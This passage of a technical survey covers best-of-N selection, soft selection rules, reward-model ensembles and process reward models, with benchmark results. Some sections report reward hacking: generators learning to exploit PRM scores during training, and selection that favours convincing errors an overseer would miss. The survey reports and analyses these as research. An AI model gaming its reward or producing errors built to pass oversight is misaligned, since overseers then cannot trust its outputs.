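In the opening example this gives N = 14. The procedure relies on the curve having only one turning point. This does not hold for every bounded true reward, although Khalaf and colleagues state it as a theorem. If the highest-scoring 0.001% of responses in the example were correct, accuracy would fall as N grew into the hundreds, then rise again as N approached 100,000. Plotting the whole curve takes little effort and guards against missing such a rise.

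### Softening the choice

The other approach is to keep a large pool but stop insisting on the top candidate. Soft best-of-N draws the returned response at random, with higher scores more likely:

$$P(\text{return } y_i)=\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of candidate i. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

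Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, makes the weights grow linearly instead of exponentially. Its strength parameter, β, is different from the β in the curve for gold scores.

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cut-off c at which the average of max(0, s − c)/β over the candidates is exactly 1. Each candidate's own value of max(0, s − c)/β is its weight, so candidates below the cut-off have weight zero.
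3. Go through candidates in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first accepted one. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

When rewards are between 0 and 1, the method makes no response more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the generator, however large N is. It can therefore guarantee a level of quality that does not fall as N grows, and with the right β its regret is of the best possible order.

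Sriraman and Block propose a simpler method, which ranks the N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. In the opening example with M = 5, the top fifth of a very large pool contains the overrated responses (1% of the pool) and correct ones (19% of the pool), so accuracy approaches 95%, while ordinary best-of-N never exceeds 83%. The general guarantee is also proved mathematically, and the paper reports no experiments.

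In the eight-candidate word problem, these rules reduce one risk but increase another. The table gives the chance that each rule returns the correct answer (18), both with the original ORM scores and with the wrong candidate c6 overrated at 0.80. The settings are arbitrary, so the table is not a ranking of the soft rules.

| Rule | Original scores | c6 overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 100% | 0% |
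| Soft best-of-8, λ = 10 | 68% | 52% |
| InferenceTimePessimism weights, β = 0.05 | 75% | 60% |
| Random choice from the top two | 100% | 50% |

A soft rule does worse than choosing the top-scoring answer when the top score is right, and better when it is wrong. It is therefore worth using only if the top score is seriously wrong often enough.

Experiments support this. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading only for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the best λ had an average true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N. In a second test, with proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, soft best-of-N held the peak value as the number of candidates grew. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the score.

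Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-N on grade-school arithmetic, using Phi-3-Mini as the generator and N = 8,192. The figures are changes relative to the accuracy of a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
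| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method corrected poor selection with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two strongest. Changing the reward model mattered far more than changing the selection rule. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers picked its best β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly outperformed the new method in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed.

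Soft rules also add a setting that someone has to choose. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set it separately for each prompt, based on the distribution of scores in the pool. Their rule behaves like best-of-N when high scores are rare and becomes more cautious when many candidates score near the maximum. They report better results than fixed rules in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the rule depends on an assumption about when scorers tend to fail, because the distribution of scores alone can't show whether the top scores are right.

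### Penalising doubtful scores

The soft rules treat all high scores alike. Yu and colleagues use a more selective method, which they call caution, to lower only the scores that look unreliable. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal states on typical responses from the generator. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a response is. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and returns the candidate with the highest result.

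Training the network requires prompts but no labels, and the extra computation per candidate is about the same as scoring it again. At N = 512, the penalty raised accuracy on grade-school arithmetic from 71.5% to 81.1%. It also raised accuracy on BigBench-Hard from 1.7% to 11.0%, although the network was trained only on arithmetic.

Selecting the most typical response and ignoring the reward model did even better on BigBench-Hard, at 22.1%. That result reflects the reward model more than the penalty, since a score is not worth correcting if selection works better without it. The method may also reject brilliant solutions, which can be as unfamiliar as deceptive ones, and these benchmarks may not expose that risk.

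Disagreement among several reward models is another reason to doubt a high score, because one model may overrate a response that the others don't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models give a correct response 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, and a wrong one 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40. The wrong response has the higher mean, 0.78 to 0.76, but the correct one has the higher minimum, 0.74 to 0.40. The correct one also wins if the system subtracts the variance from the mean, 0.76 to 0.71.

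The mean offers little protection because one or two large overestimates can outweigh an accurate score. Taking the minimum works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, but one unfairly low score can eliminate a good answer. Neither rule helps when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who write in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

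Variety among the models matters as well as their number. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) analyses how correlation between models reduces the benefit of combining them and reports that calibrating their weights reduced reward hacking in mathematics and questions about images. Scoring with k models takes about k times as much computation as scoring with one, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also criticises the extra memory required.

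### Errors that convince the overseer

All these remedies try to bring the score closer to some trusted judgement. In AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, that judgement usually comes from human overseers, who can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it measures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They illustrate the second mismatch with a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

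Selection changes which errors are returned. Suppose that half of a generator's responses are correct, 45% contain a mistake the overseer would notice, and 5% contain a convincing mistake that the overseer would miss. With a single draw, one wrong answer in ten is convincing. If the system samples many candidates and returns one that the overseer would approve, accuracy rises from 50% to 91%, but every remaining error is convincing, and the chance of receiving a convincing error rises from 5% to 9%. If those errors look slightly better than correct answers, as a confident answer may look better than an honestly uncertain one, then a system that picks the best-looking of N candidates will return almost nothing but convincing errors when N is large enough.

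A better reward model does not solve this problem, because it copies the overseer's judgement more faithfully, including the mistakes. HedgeTune would not detect the problem either if it used the overseer's ratings as the trusted measure, because those ratings would keep rising and show no peak. Detecting the decline requires information that the overseer did not have, such as the result of an executable test, the judgement of an expert with more time, or the eventual outcome of acting on the answer.

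Best-of-N can raise a response's probability at most N-fold, which gives some protection. If one response in a million is a serious deception, at most about one in 10,000 pools of 100 responses will contain one. The protection weakens as the generator gets better at producing such responses. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves may not hold for models that can.

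## Training a model to score reasoning steps

Training a process reward model (PRM) usually requires labels on individual steps. These are harder to get than labels on whole solutions, and researchers disagree about what these labels should measure.

### What a step score can mean

Three definitions are in use. A step is correct if it is true and follows from what came before. The value of a prefix is the chance that the generator will reach the right final answer from there. For a problem x and the first t steps of a solution, $s_{1:t}$,

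$$V(x,s_{1:t})=P(\text{final answer correct}\mid x,s_{1:t})$$

A step's progress is the change in value it brings, $V(x,s_{1:t})-V(x,s_{1:t-1})$. Setlur and colleagues proposed it as a training signal in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of an action.

Suppose a model has to find the last digit of 7¹⁰⁰, which is 1. Before it writes anything, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The table gives four possible first steps, with invented values.

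| First step | Correct? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7¹⁰⁰ = 7 × 7⁹⁹" | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| "7⁴ = 2,401, which ends in 1" | Yes | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| "I'll multiply it out in full. 7⁵ = 16,807" | Yes | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| "7⁴ = 2,411, which ends in 1" | No | 0.85 | +0.35 |

The first step is correct but doesn't help solve the problem. The third is correct but commits the model to computing an 85-digit number. The fourth contains a false number but helps almost as much as the second, because only the last digit matters. A scorer trained on correctness should rank the fourth step last, while one trained on value should rank it second.

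Value also depends on which generator finishes the solution. The third step would have a high value with a generator that multiplies large numbers reliably, but whether the step is correct doesn't depend on the generator. The progress of all the steps in a solution adds up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the starting value, so progress divides the credit for the result among the steps.

Many papers use "PRM" for all of these. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) points out that a PRM trained on estimates of future success is really a value model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the change in a reward model's score across a step to decide whether the step is correct. An accurate rule of this kind would accept the false fourth step in the example.

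### The network and its loss

Most PRMs start as ordinary language models. An engineer removes the layer that computes probabilities for the next token and puts in a small network that outputs a single number. A program splits the solution into steps, usually at line breaks, and the new network reads the model's hidden state at the end of each step. The score of step t is

$$r_t=\sigma\bigl(f_\theta(x,s_{1:t})\bigr)$$

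where f is the whole network, θ its weights, and σ the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number z to one between 0 and 1. Each hidden state depends only on the text before it, so a single pass over the solution gives all the scores.

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy between the score and a label $y_t$:

$$-\bigl[y_t\log r_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\bigr]$$

For a step with label 1, the loss is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.30 if the score is 0.1. The label can also be a fraction. With $y_t=0.375$, the loss is lowest when the score is 0.375. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs only comparisons between steps. It trains the network to give the better of two steps the higher score.

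Training data often stop at the first wrong step, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a line that builds on a false one. If the first error is at step j, the loss summed over the solution is then

$$-\log(1-r_j)-\sum_{t<j}\log r_t$$

This is the negative log-probability that the first j − 1 steps are right and step j is wrong. Training a PRM this way therefore trains it to locate the first error.

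### Labels from people

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared step labels with outcome labels on grade-school arithmetic. The two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, though step labels needed less data. Lightman and colleagues later made the same comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4 before its chat training), harder problems and many more labels.

The PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and in the main phase they stopped at the first bad step. The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step as one that also moves towards the solution. All other steps were negative. Under these rules "7¹⁰⁰ = 7 × 7⁹⁹" would probably be neutral, so the labels partly reflect progress as well as correctness. But the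 PRM was best at choosing solutions when neutral steps counted as good, and counting them that way makes its score mainly a measure of correctness.

Because labellers' time was expensive, Lightman and colleagues gave them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. Each of these contained at least one step that the PRM had misjudged. They collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. Only 13% of the solutions in these rounds ended in the right answer, although 74% of the labelled steps were correct. A smaller simulation suggested that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

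Choosing from up to 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the process reward model (PRM) selected a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. Its lead over voting and an outcome reward model (ORM) widened as the number of candidates grew. On recent school examinations and mathematics contests, with 100 candidates per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and voting 61.3%.

The PRM and the ORM were trained on different solutions, so comparing them was not a clean test of the two kinds of label. For a fairer test, the researchers used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small scorers on identical solutions. The scorers trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. A small number of step labels also worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which may explain the earlier tie. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to the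 difficulty of telling from an outcome label which step went wrong. On hard problems almost every solution contains an error, so learning only that a solution is wrong adds little information.

### Labels from rollouts

Math-Shepherd, a method by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, labels steps by sampling more continuations instead of using human labellers. The generator finishes the same prefix several times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 3/8, and the hard label is 1 because at least one continuation succeeded.

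The soft label estimates the value of the prefix, but eight continuations give only a rough estimate, with a standard error here of about 0.17. Labeling every step also takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs about 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this by using binary search to find the first error. If any continuation from the middle of a failed solution succeeds, the first error must be in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. A 16-step solution then needs continuations from about four prefixes instead of 16.

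The hard label can mark wrong steps as correct and correct steps as wrong, because it depends only on whether a step's estimated value is positive. If a generator recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and the wrong step then gets the label 1. A correct step on a problem so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed has a 43% chance of getting the label 0. More continuations would not distinguish the two steps, because both have the same value. In the example with 7¹⁰⁰, the false fourth step would almost always be labeled correct.

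### What Qwen learned from comparing labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team measured how much these errors matter. They trained scorers from the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested each scorer in two ways.

One test was best-of-8 selection. The other was ProcessBench, a collection of solutions to math problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or found none, and a scorer has to do the same. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so F1 is low if either accuracy is low. On the hardest set, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 95% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones,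 for an F1 of 7.7.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another model's verdict on each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

A majority vote over the same eight candidates scored 66.2%, more than any of these scorers. Training on human labels gave the best error detection with the least data, but scorers trained on Qwen's larger set of rollouts were slightly better at selecting answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Best-of-N counts such a solution as a success, so a scorer that correctly marks it down loses accuracy. They also found that several published PRMs behaved much like ORMs, giving their lowest score to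 the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

The team's remedy, consensus filtering, keeps a solution in the training set only if both automatic methods agree on where the first error is. One method estimates the location from rollouts, and the other uses a 72-billion-parameter model to check the solution. In a trial, filtering kept about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this data found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the larger model's labels.

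After filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. Requiring at least two successes out of eight for a positive label made results worse. Both findings make sense if the goal is to judge correctness, since a correct step on a hard problem should not get a low label just because the generator usually fails later.

Better step labels made the PRM much better at finding errors but only slightly better at selecting answers. The final seven-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8, 1.4 points above voting. With 72 billion parameters, the PRM selected a correct answer 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an ORM of the same size.

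A known answer can also be used to label steps without counting successes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards steps that move the model towards the answer, and its labels gave better results on ProcessBench than rollout labels.

### Training without any labels

All of these methods need people or an answer key. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither and starts instead from the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to the words of a verdict.

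1. Take a solution and guess where its first error is. Insert a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the suspected one.
2. Feed this text to the language model and read how probable it finds each sign. The sum of the logarithms measures how plausible the guess is.
3. Do the same for several solutions in one long text, so that the earlier solutions and their marks serve as examples for the later ones.
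4. Use reinforcement learning to train a PRM whose guesses get a high joint score.

Scoring solutions together can produce a very high joint score when every solution has the same mark, regardless of the real errors, so the method needs a correction. A further term in the objective keeps the PRM from settling too early on one answer.

The researchers took the probabilities from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used the same model as the base of the PRM. On the four parts of ProcessBench, the trained PRM averaged about 48, compared with 37 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judging each solution separately and 73.5 for Qwen's filtered PRM. In best-of-8 selection, however, the unsupervised PRM scored 60.1%, and eight published supervised ones scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Coverage was 69.1%, so all of them left a selection gap of about nine points.

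This near-tie reflects best-of-8 as much as the method, since the test hardly separates models that are good at finding errors from those that are poor at it. The training also relied on some human effort. It used PRM800K's solutions without their labels, but OpenAI's researchers had picked most of those solutions for being convincing and wrong.

### Solutions that correct themselves

Reasoning models often write a wrong step and then correct it. A PRM trained on PRM800K to find the first error has few examples of such corrections in its training data, because the annotators stopped labeling each solution at that error.

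Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, give each step two probabilities instead of one. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning. The repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it fixes an earlier one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step t, then

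$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\beta_t,\qquad p_0=1$$

For example, a solution might consist of a sound step, a mistake and a correction, with break probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 and repair probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The score is 0.95 after the first step, 0.10 after the second and about 0.82 after the third. If repair were impossible, the final score would be 0.09.

The formula also lets outcome labels train the model's predictions for earlier steps. The final score $p_T$ depends on every break and repair probability before it, so training to correct an error in the predicted outcome adjusts all of them. Gan and colleagues trained on step labels from a fifth of PRM800K, plus three times as many solutions with only outcome labels.

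The selection test used 500 competition problems and averaged results over pools of 8 to 128 candidates. For one generator, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a random candidate was correct 51.6% of the time. Selecting with a PRM trained only on the step labels gave 46.0%, which is worse than choosing at random. The new method gave 63.3%.

Most of that improvement seems to come from the outcome labels. A scorer trained on outcomes alone reached 62.4% with the same generator. Across all six generators, removing the repair probability lowered the new method's score by 0.8 points, while removing the outcome labels lowered it by 2.4. On ProcessBench, the two sources contributed more equally. Either one alone gave a score of 56 to 58, and both together gave 65.8.

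### Scorers that reason before they score

The PRMs above output a number immediately. A generative PRM first writes a critique of the step and then gives a verdict, such as "yes" or "no". Its score is usually the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

$$r_t=\frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}+e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

where q is the model's raw score for each word. Writing lets the scorer redo a calculation or, in GenPRM, run code to check it. Because the critique is itself a sample, the system can also draw several and combine the verdicts. The price is speed, since the scorer has to generate text for every step of every candidate.

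ThinkPRM (Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model to write long chains of verification, using a limited number of step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. It rewards a generative verifier only for judging whole solutions correctly, and the verifier learns to judge steps as a by-product.

A PRM that sees only the text so far may also give a low score to a detour that later proves useful. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its generative scorer the rest of the solution and the scorer's own verdicts on earlier steps. The scorer checks whether each step is valid, agrees with earlier steps, is used well by later ones, and still helps solve the problem. With the later steps added, the share of cases in which the scorer attributed an error to the wrong step fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. This method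 suits best-of-N, where every candidate is complete. A search that scores unfinished solutions has to complete each one first, which requires extra generation.

On ProcessBench, GPRM scored 74.3 with 4 billion parameters and 75.8 with 14 billion. The older GenPRM scored 74.3 with 7 billion, and Qwen's ordinary PRM of the same size had already reached 73.5. Generating a critique may reduce the number of labels or parameters needed, but these scores don't show a large gain in accuracy.

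### Current accuracy, and transfer to other subjects

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested 13 PRMs and 11 general models on ProcessBench. They also built a similar benchmark for science and logic, with 3,595 solutions in nine subjects. The table shows F1 scores. The general models had no special training for this task and answered without extended thinking.

| Scorer | ProcessBench (mathematics) | Science and logic |
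|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| VersaPRM (8B), trained beyond mathematics | 51.5 | 34.1 |

Extended thinking raised GPT-5.5 to 80.1 and 58.9. These recent figures are not records, since the Qwen team had reported 87.9 on ProcessBench for OpenAI's o1-mini in January 2025.

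In mathematics, the best PRMs score almost as high as general models many times their size, but outside mathematics their scores fall by about half or more. The four best PRMs missed the first error in 53% of flawed science and logic solutions, compared with 27% for the four best general models, and did worst on errors of factual knowledge. General models raised false alarms more often. Broader training data help a little. A PRM from *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), which generates step labels from formal planning problems, averaged 28.8 outside mathematics, compared with 26.5 for Qwen's mathematical PRM of the same size.

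Transfer from mathematics to code looks much better. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code, then used both to select programs from three generators on four benchmarks. The mathematical PRM did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, the code PRM did better in two, and they tied in two. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on LiveCodeBench, a single program passed 14.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the program chosen by the mathematical PRM and 18.7% for the one chosen by the code PRM.

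These results need not conflict with the poor scores in science. Selecting a program is easier than locating an error, and programs are more like calculations than biology arguments are. The code PRM may also have been a weak baseline, since a language model wrote its labels.

### Whether the scores are probabilities

One might expect about 80% of the prefixes that a PRM scores at 0.8 to lead to a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Know What You Don't Know* by finishing each prefix many times. They sorted the scores into bins and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between score and success rate.

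Qwen's 7B PRM had an error of 0.11 on competition mathematics and 0.51 on the harder AIME problems when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the generator. Almost all of this error was overestimation. The PRM's input does not identify which generator will finish the solution, so the PRM cannot lower its scores for a weak generator.

Part of this error comes from how the scores are interpreted. Qwen filtered its labels so that the scores would measure whether a step is correct. A correct first step on an AIME problem should therefore score near 1, even if the generator will almost certainly fail later. That score is overconfident only if someone reads it as a value, meaning the generator's chance of reaching the right answer.

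To get values, Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's output layer separately for each generator, using rollouts from 500 problems. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10% quantile, a cautious lower estimate. In the AIME example, the calibration error fell from 0.51 to 0.07. But a low calibration error can be uninformative. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of AIME problems, so a scorer that always outputs a number near zero would be almost perfectly calibrated.

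Recalibration matters when a system uses the score to decide how many candidates to draw, but less when it chooses among them, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) changes the order too. Its PRM predicts a mean score μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the score is reliable, and subtracts half a standard deviation:

$$s=\mu-0.5\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

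A step with μ = 0.9 scores 0.88 if κ is 50 and 0.79 if κ is 1, so a step with an uncertain estimate of 0.9 ranks below one with a reliable estimate of 0.85.

### Is it safer to supervise the process?

Lightman and colleagues argued that training with step labels is safer as well as more accurate. A model rewarded for right answers may learn to reach them in ways its developers would reject, because the answer is only a proxy for what they want. Rewarding each step directly encourages reasoning that people have approved and can follow. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. In this case the safer method performed better, so developers would have a reason to adopt it even if they were not concerned about safety.

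The experiments behind this argument only selected among finished solutions. They did not train a generator on step scores, which carries the greatest risk of exploitation. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on PRM scores can exploit flaws in the PRM without reasoning any better.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that had learned from PRM800K's human labels, and training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations as the model learned to exploit the scores. With their unsupervised PRM as the only reward, the same model finished training without visible exploitation. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both PRMs. The researchers have not fully explained the difference, but training the PRM on human labels did not stop Qwen2.5-Math-7B from exploiting it.

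The safety argument also requires labels that record whether a person would accept the step. Rollout labels instead mark a step as good if the generator tends to reach the right answer from it, even when the step is false, as with "7⁴ = 2,411". A PRM trained on rollout labels therefore still scores steps by their outcomes, the proxy that process supervision was meant to remove.

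## Using step scores to rank solutions and guide search

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. A system can use these scores to rank candidates once they are all complete, or to drop weak prefixes while the generator is still writing. Dropping weak prefixes avoids the computation that ranking uses to complete solutions that went wrong early, but one mistaken low score can remove a good solution before the generator has finished it.

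### Turning step scores into one number

Ranking needs a step-score rule. For a solution whose k steps have scores $r_1,\ldots,r_k$, the common rules are

$$\text{last}=r_k,\qquad \text{minimum}=\min_t r_t,\qquad \text{product}=\prod_{t=1}^{k} r_t,\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t$$

Lightman and colleagues used the product, while *VersaPRM* (2025) works with the other three. Applied to the eight candidates from the word problem, whose correct answer is 18, they give these scores, with the highest in each column in bold:

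| Candidate | Final answer | Last | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 20 | .70 | .60 | .38 | .73 |
| c2 | 20 | .60 | .50 | .26 | .65 |
| c3 | 20 | .50 | .50 | .23 | .63 |
| c4 | 18 | .80 | **.80** | **.58** | **.83** |
| c5 | 18 | .90 | .75 | .54 | .82 |
| c6 | 24 | **.95** | .30 | .26 | .72 |
| c7 | 15 | .30 | .30 | .07 | .43 |
| c8 | 16 | .20 | .20 | .04 | .40 |

Ranking by the last score selects c6 and returns 24, which is wrong. The PRM gave c6's first step only 0.30, but the later steps look fine, and this rule uses only the final step's score. The other three rules select c4 and return 18.

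The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, and multiplying the scores would count the same risk of error several times. The product or the minimum is the natural choice when each score estimates only whether its own step is correct, because the last score then contains no information about earlier steps.

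The evidence only partly supports this reasoning. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last score works poorly for PRMs trained on human step labels and much better for those trained on rollouts. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, also got their best results from the last score, with a PRM trained on rollouts. But Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in best-of-8 selection on three benchmarks, and Math-Shepherd's PRM, the standard example of training on rollouts, averaged 80.4% with the product and 78.3% with the last score. Qwen's 7B PRM averaged 81.3% and 80.6%, and Skywork-PRM-7B averaged 80.2% and 80.6%. The origin of the labels is therefore not enough to tell which rule will work best. Testing every rule on the same saved scores is a better guide and takes almost no extra compute.

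Length also affects the ranking. Every extra step lowers the product unless its score is exactly 1. Twenty steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.36, while four steps at 0.80 multiply to 0.41, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though its steps score lower. This penalty is right if the scores are accurate, independent probabilities, because a longer solution has more chances to go wrong, but not if the PRM never gives a score above 0.95. The sum favors longer solutions instead, since twenty steps at 0.5 add up to 10 and four steps at 0.95 add up to only 3.8.

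Using the mean removes the length bias, but a solution with an error can still score well. A solution with nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 has a mean of 0.905, slightly above a four-step solution that scores 0.90 throughout. Using the minimum would rank the first solution lower, but longer solutions have more steps that the PRM could wrongly score low. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 3% of correct steps, 11% of flawless four-step solutions contain such a score, compared with 46% of flawless twenty-step solutions.

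*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) compared the minimum step score with the mean and the geometric mean, which is the product corrected for length. The minimum was clearly better than both for scores of whether a step is valid, but averaging was slightly better than taking the worst step for scores of whether a step is redundant. The paper attributes this to its redundancy scores being less accurate, since averaging reduces noise.

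*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) gives the broadest comparison of rules for combining step scores into one score per solution. It tested them with best-of-8 selection on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged 72.7% with the last score, 72.2% with the minimum, 72.1% with the mean and 72.0% with the product, and these four did not differ significantly. The maximum (68.8%) and the sum (67.6%) were significantly worse, and both did worse than a plain majority vote.

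A PRM can also score all the steps together, so that no formula is needed to combine separate step scores. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen's PRM all the steps so far as one block of text and took a single score at the end. As the budget grew, results on 100 competition problems improved more with this method than with the last step's score, the minimum or the product.

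### Weighting votes by step scores

Step scores, combined by one of these rules, can also serve as the weights in a weighted vote. In the eight-candidate example, the choice of rule decides the result:

| Weight given to each candidate | Total for 20 | Total for 18 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 1.80 | 1.70 | 20 |
| Minimum | 1.60 | 1.55 | 20 |
| Mean | 2.02 | 1.65 | 20 |
| Product | 0.86 | 1.12 | 18 |

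For 18 to win a weighted vote, its candidates' average weight must be more than 1.5 times that of the candidates for 20. The ratio is 1.42 for the last score, 1.45 for the minimum and 1.23 for the mean. It is 1.95 for the product, because multiplying three scores spreads the candidates further apart. The minimum and the mean therefore select the right answer in best-of-8 but not in a weighted vote. Weighting protects against a single overrated candidate, such as c6, but it also brings back some of the plain vote's bias towards the common answer.

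In practice, weighted voting seems to improve only slightly on best-of-N. Puri and colleagues found that, with 64 candidates per problem on MATH-500, it scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher for each of their four generators.

### Four ways to search

Beam search is the simplest form of reward-guided search. In the version Snell and colleagues describe, N is the number of prefixes in each round and M is the number of continuations per surviving prefix.

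1. Sample N first steps.
2. Score each prefix with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M prefixes with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Sample M next steps from each surviving prefix, which brings the number back to N.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions are complete, then choose among them by score or by weighted vote.

The generator writes about as much text as it would for N complete solutions, and the PRM also has to score every prefix. With M = 1, nothing is discarded, so the method is ordinary sampling followed by selection. If only one prefix is kept each round, the method is greedy search.

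Suppose the eight first steps in the word problem are the first round, with scores of .90, .85, .90, .80, .75, .30, .60 and .70 for c1 to c8. If the search keeps the best three, it keeps c1, c2 and c3, which all went on to answer 20, and discards the only two first steps known to lead to the correct answer, 18. It might still recover, because a fresh continuation of c1's first step could lead to 18. If the search keeps four, c4 also survives. If those four then continue as they did in the table, c4 wins under all four step-score rules. Ranking by the last score now works too, because the search dropped c6 after its weak first step.

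Lookahead search tries to avoid such early mistakes by judging a step on what follows from it.

1. For each new prefix in a beam search, let the generator write up to k further steps at temperature zero.
2. Score the end of this extension and use that as the score of the prefix.
3. Discard the extension, keep the best prefixes and continue as in beam search.

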